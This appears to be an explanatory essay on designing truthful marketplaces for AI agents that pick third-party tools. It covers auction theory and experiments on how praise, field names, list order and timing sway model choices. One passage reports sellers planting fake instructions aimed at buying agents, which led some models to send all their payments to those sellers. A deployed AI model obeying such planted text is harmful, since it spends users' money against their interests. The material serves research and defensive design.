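# Incentive-compatible marketplaces for AI agents choosing among third-party services

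## How agents pick services, and what would make listings truthful

An incentive-compatible marketplace for AI agents is a market whose rules make honest description the most profitable choice for sellers. The buyers are AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out a user's task and decide on the steps themselves. Many of those steps require outside services. An agent booking a trip needs live fares, and an agent repairing software may hand part of the job to another company's agent. The agent then has to choose among services from unfamiliar sellers, and most of its information about those services comes from the sellers' own descriptions.

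A listing is the text that a provider (the firm or person offering a service) publishes about the service. It usually gives a name, a description and the parameters that a caller must fill in, and sometimes a price. Some of the text makes claims, which are statements that are true or false of the service, such as "completes 90% of tasks". Other parts are praise, such as "the tool professionals trust", which no test could refute. A provider loses nothing by publishing praise, or by publishing false claims unless the market penalizes them. The design problem is to penalize false claims at a cost lower than the losses they cause.

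### From listing to payment

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find one another and share work. MCP in particular is widely used. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, two of its maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), count more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month a year earlier. These downloads give some idea of how much software now uses the protocol, though they don't measure purchases.

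The provider first writes the listing. Under the current MCP standard, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool needs a unique name and a schema of the inputs it expects, and it carries a description in ordinary language. The provider may add a schema of the outputs and "annotations" about how the tool behaves. An A2A provider writes an "agent card" instead. Google Cloud's developer reference *AgentCard* lists its required fields, which include a name, a description of what the agent can do, and a list of skills. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after both standards, the provider posts the card at a fixed address on its own website, and other agents can also get cards from a registry. A registry is a directory where providers publish listings and agents search them.

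Next, a search engine cuts down the candidates before the model sees any of them, because a model can read only so much text at once and reading costs money. Some evidence of how severe this cut is comes from shopping. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran 11,307 trials of consumer agents, and Moore and Moore (2026), in *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, report that Muse, the agent Meta launched in September 2026, pulls at most 50 options from a catalogue. When it also browses the web, it opens three product pages on average. The firm is an investor that hopes this market will grow, so these figures need independent confirmation.

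Then the model reads the remaining listings, picks a tool and calls it. The worked example in the MCP standard is a tool named "get_weather", with a one-line description and a single parameter, a city or zip code. The model selects it based on that text, the application sends "New York", and the tool returns 72°F, partly cloudy. Nobody checks the answer against the actual weather. If a provider has declared a schema for its outputs, the standard says that its results must fit the schema and that the application should check that they do, but a wrong temperature in the right field would still pass. The standard also requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, which is sensible but leaves open how a server becomes trusted. It recommends that a person be able to veto any call, but that person would usually have only the same listing to go on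 as the model.

An MCP tool definition has no field for a price, so payment comes last and happens elsewhere. Some shopping agents pay through a commerce protocol, in which the store gives them access to its checkout, while others fill in the forms on the store's own pages as a person would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by a fraud-prevention company, reports that 80% of agent orders on the merchant network it describes were placed through these forms in the week of 23 November 2026.

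So far, agents spend little money, at least in retail. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times report cited by Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. That is about one two-thousandth of Stripe's $40 billion total for the same days of 2025. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over that period as in the previous year's peak season, though the multiple is that large mostly because the previous year's base was tiny. Still, the rules for these markets are being settled now, while they are easy to change.

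### What changes when the buyer is an agent

In principle, an agent can shop far more thoroughly than a person. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic essay on agents as market participants, predicts that agents will weigh thousands of options at once, where a person would sample a few, and will read every review. Muse's 50 options and three pages suggest that agents do not yet read everything they could, presumably because somebody has to pay for the reading.

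Easy testing may matter more. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents will interview and test other agents before relying on them. An agent can send ten trial calls to a translation service in a minute, which is more testing than anyone hiring a human translator would ask of each candidate.

However, agents depend on text. A person can learn a lot about a seller from a shop's premises or a salesman's manner, but an agent has only words and numbers, many of them supplied by the seller. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) notes that agents are less susceptible to advertisements made for human eyes. This helps only if nobody learns to write advertisements for agents.

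An agent works fast enough to repeat a bad choice a thousand times before its user looks. Different agents also tend to choose alike. In the trials that Moore and Moore describe, a product that one of four agents picked had a 73% chance of also being picked by at least one other, so a misleading listing that works on one agent may work on much of the market. The user can't easily spot a bad choice either. As Manchon and two co-authors (2026) point out in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, a shopper who sends an agent gets back a short list, without the products the agent dropped or any way to tell whether a seller paid for its place.

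### Hidden quality and hidden effort

*The Market for "Lemons"* (George Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of markets in which the seller knows more than the buyer, using second-hand cars as its example. Suppose a car is worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to its owner, with all values equally likely, and 50% more to any buyer. Every car should therefore be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so there is a single price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. The same problem arises at every other price, so no cars are sold.

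Hidden quality is a fact about the thing on offer that the seller knows and the buyer does not, as with the owners and their cars. For an agent buying a service, it might be the success rate or the age of the data. (A new provider may not know its own success rate either, which is a separate problem.) Hidden effort is what the provider does after winning the job that the buyer cannot see, such as running a cheaper model than usual. The difference matters for design because a perfect inspection before the job would reveal hidden quality but would not control what the provider does afterward.

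### An example with two providers

A user's agent has a task that is worth $10 if it is completed and nothing otherwise. Provider A succeeds 90% of the time and spends $4 per attempt. Provider B succeeds 60% of the time and spends $2 per attempt. Hiring A produces $9 of expected value for $4, a surplus of $5. Hiring B produces $6 for $2, a surplus of $4, so A is the better choice.

The agent does not know these numbers, so it holds an auction. Each provider states a success rate and asks a price. The agent scores each offer as $10 times the stated success rate, minus the price asked, and hires the provider with the higher score. Under a second-price rule, an idea that goes back to William Vickrey in 1961, the winner receives the highest price it could have asked and still won, so its own asking price never sets its payment. A provider that asks more than its cost risks losing a profitable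 job, and one that asks less risks winning a job at a loss, so each provider does best to ask exactly its cost.

The rule works if the agent knows the providers' true success rates, but it fails if both claim 100% and the agent believes them.

| | Agent knows the true rates | Both claim 100%, agent believes it |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 9 − 4 = 5 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B's score | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
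| Winner | A | B |
| Payment, whether or not the task succeeds | $5 | $4 |
| Winner's expected profit | $1 | $2 |
| User's expected gain | $4 | $2 |

Over a thousand tasks, the user pays B $4,000 and gets about 600 completed. Paying A $5,000 would have gotten about 900 completed. B makes more profit than A would have, and the user gains half as much.

If A honestly reports its true 90%, it scores 5 and loses, because B can beat that score by claiming anything above 70%. Exaggerating doesn't help A either, because both can claim perfection and B is cheaper. To outscore B, A would have to accept $2 for work that costs it $4. A's sensible responses are to leave, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's market, or to cut its own costs and become like B.

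A sceptical agent does no better. Suppose it has learned that every provider claims 100%, so it ignores the claims and assumes a 75% success rate for both. A then scores 3.5 and B scores 5.5, so B wins again and the payment is again $4. Discounting every listing by the same amount doesn't change their order, and the cheaper provider wins because the agent can tell them apart only by price. To choose better, the agent needs information about how their success rates differ.

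Even the results in the good column of the table would no longer hold if services could hide how much effort they put in. If A wins at $5 and secretly does B's $2 version of the work, its profit rises from $1 to $3, because it is paid $5 either way.

### What "incentive-compatible" means

Rules are incentive-compatible when a participant does best by reporting truthfully. In the strongest form, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for the participant whatever the others do. A weaker form makes truthful reporting best only if the others are truthful too, which is less reliable when many of them are software run by strangers.

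The auction above only half meets that standard, because asking one's true cost is a dominant strategy, but so is claiming a 100% success rate. The winner receives $10 times its claimed success rate, minus the rival's score, so every ten percentage points of exaggeration add $1 to its payment and nothing to its cost. A provider with no later business to lose therefore has no reason to claim less than 100%.

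Incentive compatibility is also easy to achieve on its own. If an agent ignored all listings and hired by lottery at a fixed price, providers would have no reason to lie, but the agent would hire B half the time. The aim is a rule under which providers tell the truth and the agent can use what they report to choose between them.

The revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson among others worked out in the 1970s, narrows the search for a rule that makes listings truthful. For any scheme in which every participant plays its best strategy, whether it uses bargaining, bonds, discounts or something else, there is a simpler scheme that reaches the same outcome by asking participants what they know, and in which telling the truth is a best reply. To see why, suppose the marketplace operator asks each provider for its cost and success rate, then plays the strategy that a provider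 with those figures would have chosen for itself. A provider gains nothing by lying, because the operator already plays the provider's best strategy when it tells the truth.

The principle is most useful for showing what is impossible. If no direct, truthful rule gets A hired, no more complicated scheme will. The principle assumes that the operator sticks to its rules and that any provider can make any report. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1986 that it can fail when evidence rules out some lies but not others, which may be the case in a marketplace that requires documents or test results.

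### When the truth of a claim shows

Whether any rule can reward truthful listings depends on when the truth becomes known. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before buying, such as the style of a dress, from those that the buyer discovers only through use, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added qualities that ordinary use never reveals. In their example, a patient recovers from having an appendix removed and still does not know whether the operation was necessary.

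Before using a service, an agent can check whether it responds, accepts the parameters in its listing, and charges the stated price. After using it, the agent can check whether a booking exists. But the agent can't check a provider's promise not to keep the user's data, even after use, because a service that deletes the data returns the same answer as one that copies it.

When trials are cheap enough, users can check some claims before they use a service instead of after. No amount of testing can verify the promise about the data. In the example, ten trial tasks with each provider would cost $60 in total at the providers' own costs. B would succeed in nine or more of its ten about 5% of the time, and A would fall short of nine about 26% of the time, so the trials separate the two fairly well but not perfectly. Choosing A over B is worth $2 a task to the user, so it takes 30 real tasks to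 recover the cost of testing. A user with only one task should not run the trials, but an operator who tests once and publishes the result for everybody should, provided that the provider works no harder in the trial than it does afterwards. Testing is much easier to justify for a weather lookup that costs a fraction of a cent.

The available instruments differ mainly in how soon the truth of a claim must be known for them to work. Bids reveal what providers know about their costs, but by themselves they reveal nothing about quality. Payment by result depends on how the service turned out, and it fixes the two-provider example as long as success is visible soon after use. Tests check claims before the buyer pays. A stake is a deposit that a provider loses if somebody shows its claim to be false, so it can work with slower proof. Ratings pass one buyer's experience to the next, if the raters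 are real buyers and not false identities, which are accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. Labels put claims into a standard form, which makes them easier to compare but doesn't make them more truthful. Law adds penalties from outside the market, but only for providers that a court can reach and against whom somebody has evidence. For certain uncheckable claims, including the promise about the user's data, there is a proof that no payment rule based on what the buyer sees can make honesty pay.

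## Tool registries and simulated shops: what sways a language model's choice

The auction in the two-provider example needs an agent that scores every listing by a fixed formula. A language model instead reads the whole listing, and anything in the text can sway its choice, including a boast or the name of an input field. So can the listing's place on the page. Researchers have measured these effects by showing models the same services in different words or in a different order. The results matter for market design because proofs that providers do best by being honest usually assume a buyer who responds only to what providers claim.

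### Praise against checkable claims

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether praise alone changes which tool an agent picks. Each trial gave a model one user request and two tool listings, and the model had to call exactly one tool. Both listings had the same functional description, but Wang added text to one, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Neutral filler kept the lengths about equal, so a model wouldn't pick the praised listing just because it was longer. Wang also ran every trial with the tools in the opposite order.

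Wang preregistered the main experiments, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis in a dated document before the first trial, which leaves less room to hunt for patterns afterwards. The experiments tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on tasks such as weather lookup, web search and sending email. The main analysis used eleven kinds of task, and Wang held back three more to run once at the end.

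The strongest treatment combined a superlative, appeals to popularity and authority, and a promise of good outcomes. It raised nano's picks of the praised tool from 53% to 96% and mini's from 47% to 90%, a gain of about 43 percentage points for each. On the held-back tasks, the gains were 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. A superlative alone added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, but on the held-back tasks no single kind of praise passed the corrected significance test, which could detect only large effects. Wang calls the results provisional because blind raters have not yet confirmed that the phrases make no checkable claims. That concern seems fair for a phrase like "popular among agent developers".

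When Wang added a verifiable specification to some listings ("Forecast grid resolution 9 km; model updated every 6 hours"), picks rose by 28 points for nano and 40 for mini. The lone superlative raised picks about as much, which is more worrying than the 43 points. If a market fined providers for false figures but not for praise, a provider could delete its figures, call its tool world-class, and keep its traffic. The fines would make true claims rare as well as false ones.

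When two tools are equally good, a user loses nothing if praise decides between them. Wang therefore also put the praise on tools that could not do the job. Praise never led either model to choose a tool with the wrong coverage or language, such as a US-only forecast service for a question about Nairobi. But when the tool failed because a number was too small, stacked praise raised nano's picks of it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. Wang separated these cases after seeing the data, and the split rests on four kinds of task for nano and two for mini, so the exact figures are less reliable than the 43 points.

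The mistakes cluster where the request is harder to compare with the tools' limits. One request involved a 300 MB file, and the tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano picked the wrong tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Another request was to email 120 subscribers, and the tools had limits of 3 and 500 recipients. Praise raised the error rate on that request only from 0% to 20%.

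### Field names, and a model of choice

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested advertising copy as well as parts of a listing that people don't usually think of as advertising. They started from records of 367,174 MCP tools in five registries. The 169 records of tools named "send_email" had 78 different sets of parameters. For example, one tool might call the recipient field "to" and another "recipient_id".

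They then built their own tools for five common tasks and changed one field at a time: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. Five models chose among two, three or five of these tools, and each tool appeared equally often in each place. To separate the effect of the edit from the effect of place, Li and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives every option a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

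Pr(pick tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has one version of the field, usually the more common one, and 0 if it has the other. β is how much that version adds to the score, and γᵢ is how much place i adds. The choice depends only on differences in score, so if the scores of two tools in equally good places differ by β, the odds of picking the favored one are e^β to 1. Among the effects clearly different from zero, the median size was 1.48 for server names, or odds of about 4 to 1, and 3.82 for parameters, or about 46 to 1.

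Renaming an email tool's "to" input field as "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10% in two-tool contests, depending on the model, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" looks like a request for an internal identifier when the user has supplied an email address. The penalty disappeared when both tools carried the same explanation of the field, which supports that reading. The models were reasonably using the name as evidence of whether the tool suited the task, but a provider could still lose most of its traffic over a name that has no bearing on how well it delivers email.

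In the same experiments, some requests asked the agent to copy in a second person, and only one of the two tools had a "cc" field. Encouragingly for registry designers, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Without that requirement, the models picked the same tool in 45% to 63% of trials and the first-listed tool in at least 81%. When the requirement applied but the compatible tool also used the name "recipient_id", three of the five models picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials, although it was still the only tool with a field for the second person.

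Clear descriptions also sway a model's choice. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 cases in which a description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter. The team then took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one listing in each group to be accurate and complete. GPT-4o-mini picked the rewritten server 72% of the time, against 20% by chance. This is encouraging because an honest provider can gain by describing its service well when its rivals describe theirs badly. But the code behind the listing had not changed, so the server was chosen more often only because of the writing.

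### Place in the list and speed of reply

When two listings were identical, Wang's models picked the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of about 72 percentage points. The gap was smaller on the held-back tasks, at 65 points for nano and 35 for mini. In an exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead picked the second tool 79% of the time. Li and colleagues found an even stronger preference for the first tool in one of their tasks, placing an order, where all five models picked it in at least 92% of trials when the two tools differed only in their names.

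Shopping agents behave similarly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that showed eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored the top row. For the Claude and GPT models, moving up a row was worth about as much as halving the price, and for Gemini it offset a 17% price increase. The models favored different columns, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preferred row from the bottom to the top. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and it persisted when they received a plain text list with no page layout.

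Other experiments found much less position bias. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 points less often than the first. Most models were nearly neutral, and one older Gemini model had the largest gap, about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports little position bias in most language models and more in people.

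These findings can be reconciled because order mostly breaks ties. Hotels differ in price and other features, which give a model other grounds for choosing. Wang's data show the same pattern within one experiment. Nano's 72-point gap for identical listings fell to 47 points when equivalent listings were worded differently, and to zero when a coverage limit determined the choice. In a registry with dozens of near-identical email tools, however, ties would be common, and the top place would be valuable enough to sell, as search engines sell theirs.

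When an option arrives can matter more than where it appears on a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In the larger version, 100 customers look for a meal or a contractor among 300 businesses.

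The simulation scores each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price paid. The value is twice the average price of the items requested, and the customer receives it only if the business meets every requirement. If a meal costs $20 on average, it is worth $40 to the customer, who gains $22 by paying $18 for it at a restaurant that meets every requirement. If the restaurant lacks the parking the customer asked for, the customer loses the $18. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

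When search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better purchases. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer.

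The first offer to arrive won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10- to 30-fold, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 60% against 13%, or about 4.5-fold. A business in this market should therefore spend money on answering faster before spending it on better food. An auction rule can't help, because an auction compares bids and these agents often stopped at the first acceptable one. An operator could hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together in random order. This would remove the advantage of answering first but add some delay.

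### What a sentence is worth

Allouah and colleagues also attached badges to products at random. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" badge lowered it to 8% or 9%. An agent has some reason to trust a badge that the store awards, but a seller can add similar words to its product description for free.

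Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such words are worth in money. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences looked equally powerful, since each won at least 95% of choices. But the price increases needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones.

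Some of that premium may be justified, because if 100,000 customers really chose a pair of headphones, that is evidence of quality. But one of the largest premiums went to "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences report the same fact, so that premium is entirely for wording. These experiments used GPT-4o as the reference model, and newer models may be less easily swayed.

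Sellers can find such advantages without knowing why they work. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, and told it not to invent features. The product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but a few raised it by 15 points or more. A seller with a real catalogue could try hundreds of versions and keep the ones that increase sales.

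Sellers can also sway models by lying. The Magentic experiments compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones, which used fake awards, invented customer numbers and reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of text posing as instructions to the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the manipulation too, although the stronger fake instructions had some success with Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did badly, often sending all their payments to sellers who used fake instructions. Several research groups have gone beyond hand-written tricks, using software to tune listing text until models select it, and some of that text has gotten past the defenses they tried.

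### Why praise pays every provider

The logit model makes the incentive problem easy to state. Let each tool's score have two terms, one for its claims (including its price) and one for its wording:

scoreᵢ = claimsᵢ + wordingᵢ

Praise that adds w to the wording term multiplies the tool's odds against any rival by e^w, whatever the rival does. Wang estimates this multiplier at about 23 for nano and 10 for mini, using the stacked praise. With two equally good tools and a multiplier of 23, a provider's share of the traffic is:

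| | Rival's listing is plain | Rival's listing has praise |
|---|---|---|
| Own listing is plain | 50% | 4% |
| Own listing has praise | 96% | 50% |

Praise gains the provider 46 points in either column, so it is the best choice as long as it costs less than 46% of the traffic's value, or 92% of the provider's fair share (82% with the multiplier of 10). A few flattering sentences cost almost nothing. If both providers add them, the traffic returns to an even split and both have paid for the writing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off.

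Suppose that the tools differ in quality, and that on claims alone a good tool beats a poor one by odds of 9 to 1. If only the poor tool's provider adds the praise, the odds become 23 to 9 in the poor tool's favor, and it gets 72% of the traffic. The good tool's provider can restore the original odds only by adding praise too. An honest provider who dislikes boasting, or doesn't know that it works, loses most of its business to a worse competitor.

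The two-term model overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that praise has the same effect everywhere. In Wang's trials with numeric limits, praise multiplied the odds by about 5.5 (from 16% to 51%), well short of 23. Where a coverage limit ruled a tool out, praise had no effect. A better model would shrink the wording term when the claims decide the choice. Praise would still help in the remaining cases, which are common in a crowded market.

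The same wording term breaks the auction from the two-provider example, even if the operator has verified both providers' success rates. Without the term, A wins by 5 points to 4, as it should. Suppose B's listing contains praise that sways the selecting agent as much as a $2 discount would. B's score rises to 6, and B wins. B could have asked up to $3 and still won, so it is paid $3 and makes $1 after its $2 cost. The user's expected gain falls from $4 to $3.

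B's stated success rate is correct and its price equals its cost, so a penalty for false claims would not apply to it. The operator is unlikely to know that the praise was worth $2. If it calculates the payment from the published scoring formula, it pays B $1 for work that costs B $2. B would then do better to ask for more than its cost and lose the job, so the guarantee that a provider should always ask its true cost also fails. The proof holds only if the agent that picks the winner uses the same scores as the rule that sets the payment.

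### Changing what the agent reads

If the wording term causes the trouble, a registry can try to remove it. Wang tested this by presenting the same numeric limits as labeled fields, with no sales text. Nano chose correctly 49% of the time when it read prose that praised the weaker tool, and 88% of the time when it read the fields. Switching from prose to fields accounted for 26 points of that gain, and deleting the praise accounted for the other 13. Mini rose from 89% to 100%, and deleting the praise accounted for the whole gain.

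The headline improvement overstates how much fields help. Nano was already right 84% of the time when it read ordinary prose without praise. Fields seem to help mainly because a boast does less damage next to a clearly labeled number. This suggests that a registry should state limits in labeled fields and keep sales copy away from the agent until it has chosen, both of which are easy changes. A third easy change is to randomize the list order, which doesn't stop an agent from favoring the top place but gives each provider an equal chance of being there.

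Labels and warnings look like weaker remedies. In Wang's exploratory experiments, a "Sponsored" label on the sales-heavy listing cut its share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models and by only 3 points in DeepSeek-V3. Four of the five models still chose the labeled listing more than half the time. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners shifted the choices of only Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. A registry serves agents from many makers, so a remedy that depends on the agent's judgment will protect only some users.

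Putting a claim in a field does not make it true. Wang did not test verification, and a false "500 recipients" in a field would presumably be at least as convincing as the same figure in prose. Removing praise leaves providers to compete on claims, which gives dishonest providers an advantage if nobody checks those claims.

Providers can also compete outside the listing. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each rental included an optional add-on, preselected by the seller, that an assistant could cancel online. Assistants saved their users $13.70 per renter-day when the sellers' terms were fixed, but only $8.70 once sellers could adapt. The sellers raised the daily rate and cut their fees, recovering part of the lost money through a price that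 everyone could see.

That response is fairly benign, and renters without assistants were not detectably worse off for it. Sellers could do more harm by obstructing cancellation. Assistants with authority to act cancelled the add-on in time on 97% of rentals, but on 13% or less when the seller accepted cancellations only by telephone. Few sellers in this market chose obstruction, and using a different AI model as the seller changed how sellers set their fees. The simulated renters read far more small print than people do, so these numbers shouldn't serve as forecasts for real car rental. They do show that a registry's fields need to cover fees and cancellation as well as performance, because sellers can otherwise hide bad terms in whatever the registry omits.

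### Whether stronger models resist

Better models may reduce these effects, though not necessarily eliminate them. A careful buyer ignores "world-class" and converts megabytes to gigabytes, and models keep getting more careful. Mini made fewer praise-induced mistakes than the smaller nano. No false description swayed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Magentic experiments. In Wang's exploratory work, no single kind of praise moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by more than 3 points.

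Resistance to one influence doesn't carry over to the others, though. Sonnet 4.5 ignored the fake awards but took the first offer 100% of the time in some Magentic conditions. Sonnet 4.6 still chose a listing full of sales language over a neutral one 68% of the time, and it strongly favored the second slot. When one of five tools in a registry had sales-heavy text, Sonnet 4.6 picked that tool 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Three other models picked it every time.

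Li and colleagues ran the newest models in these experiments, in August and September 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. All five met the explicit requirement for a second recipient, but list order strongly influenced their choices when the tools differed only in name. Li and colleagues switched reasoning off, or to its minimum for Gemini, which is how a developer might run a model that makes thousands of small choices a day. The strongest models could well do better with reasoning on, but reasoning costs money and may not be worth it on a very cheap call.

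Relying on better models is a reasonable solution when the problem is that models are swayed by praise or make arithmetic slips. It is a weaker solution for ties, where the agent has no good reason to prefer either tool and chooses by habit. It doesn't work for false claims, because an agent can't distinguish a false success rate from a true one by reading it.

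## Search-advertising auctions: truthful bids, unchecked products

For more than 25 years, search engines have used auctions to rank sellers who write their own descriptions. An advertiser writes a short advertisement, picks the search phrases it should appear beside, and bids an amount per click. These auctions brought in more than 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005, according to *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006), the standard economic analysis of them. With the right payment rule, an advertiser does best to bid exactly what a click is worth to it, but even a truthful bid is no evidence that the advertised product exists.

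### Two prices for the same slot

Edelman and colleagues use an example with two advertising slots for one search phrase. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If each bids its true value, the $10 advertiser gets the top slot, the $4 advertiser gets the second, and the $2 advertiser gets nothing.

In the generalized second-price auction (GSP), which Google introduced in 2002, each winner pays a price per click equal to the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it. If the top three bids are $10, $4 and $2, the $10 bidder pays $4 a click, or $800 an hour for 200 clicks. The $4 bidder pays $2 a click, or $200 an hour for 100 clicks.

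The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction (VCG) instead charges each winner for the losses it causes the other bidders. Without the $10 advertiser, the $4 advertiser would move up and gain 100 clicks, worth $400, and the $2 advertiser would get the second slot's 100 clicks, worth $200. The $10 advertiser therefore pays $600. The $4 advertiser pays $200, because without it the $2 advertiser would get those same 100 clicks.

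| Per hour | GSP | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| $10 advertiser pays | $800 | $600 |
| $4 advertiser pays | $200 | $200 |
| $10 advertiser's profit | $1,200 | $1,400 |
| $4 advertiser's profit | $200 | $200 |
| Search engine's revenue | $1,000 | $800 |

With these numbers, nobody gains by misreporting under either rule. If the $10 advertiser dropped to the second slot under GSP, it would pay only $2 a click but earn $800 instead of $1,200.

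Now suppose the second slot gets 199 clicks. Under GSP, the $10 advertiser still earns $1,200 if it bids truthfully. If it bids $3 instead, it falls to the second slot, pays $2 per click, and earns $1,592. Economists use the term "shading" for bidding below one's true value to get a better price.

Shading is profitable under GSP because an advertiser that moves up pays the higher price on all its clicks. The top slot costs $800 and the second costs $398, so the one additional click costs $402. Under VCG, the top slot would cost $402 and the second would still cost $398, so the additional click would cost $4, its value to the advertiser that lost it. The $10 advertiser would earn $1,598 by bidding truthfully and $1,592 by shading.

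VCG in effect sells clicks in layers. In the original example, the $10 advertiser pays $2 for each of its first 100 clicks and $4 for each of the next 100. Other advertisers' bids set each layer's price, and an advertiser that bids its true value buys exactly the layers worth more to it than they cost. This makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy.

GSP can still produce the right ranking. In the original example, suppose the $4 advertiser bids $3 and the other two bid truthfully. No advertiser can gain by changing its bid, the ranking stays the same, and everyone pays the VCG price. Edelman and colleagues prove that such bids always exist. They also show that the search engine earns at least as much in any other stable outcome where no advertiser would rather trade places with the one above it.

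The proof assumes that advertisers know what a click is worth to their rivals. That is plausible for a phrase searched thousands of times a day, because advertisers can experiment with their bids. When an agent hires a translation service once, from a list of services it has never dealt with, those services have no such chance to learn. A truthful payment rule is therefore more useful in agent markets than it was in search.

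### Bidding robots at Overture

Overture, which began selling clicks by auction in 1997, charged each advertiser the amount it bid. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) describes the bidding cycles that resulted. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another. When the first bids 60 cents, the second bids 61 and takes the top slot. The first has no reason to keep paying 60 cents for second place, so it drops to the minimum bid of 5 cents. The second drops to 6 cents, the first raises its bid to 7, and they climb back up a penny at a time.

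Many advertisers used software that made these moves for them. Edelman and Ostrovsky examined bids placed on 1,000 popular phrases between June 2002 and June 2003, and found the same sawtooth pattern for most phrases, most of the time. The advertiser that valued the top slot most held it only about half the time, or less if more than two advertisers were competing.

The cycles can also cost the search engine money. If the price spends equal time at each step between 5 and 60 cents, it averages 32.5 cents, whereas a second-price auction with truthful bids would bring in 60. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimate from actual data that VCG would have raised revenue by about 7% on phrases with at least ten bidders, but would have earned about a third less than Overture's auction when averaged over all phrases. These estimates probably understate VCG's revenue because they treat an advertiser's highest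 bid in a week as its true value.

Charging advertisers their own bids also favors those who can revise their bids fastest. In the market with values of $10, $4 and $2, Edelman and colleagues show that the advertiser with the $10 value could use a fast bidding robot to hold the top slot against slower human rivals for about $2.02 a click. The simulated agents in the Magentic experiments gave a similar advantage to whichever business answered first. Software agents can revise a bid many times a second, so charging providers their own bids in an agent marketplace would probably produce faster versions of Overture's bidding cycles.

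Overture switched to GSP after Google did, but advertisers kept adjusting their bids in response to one another. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertiser for ten phrases about every seven minutes in March and April 2005. On both Google and Yahoo, which had bought Overture, advertisers held the top position for a median of 14 minutes. Some of those changes may have had non-strategic causes, such as a daily budget running out, but advertisers' true values are unlikely to change four times an hour.

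### Quality scores

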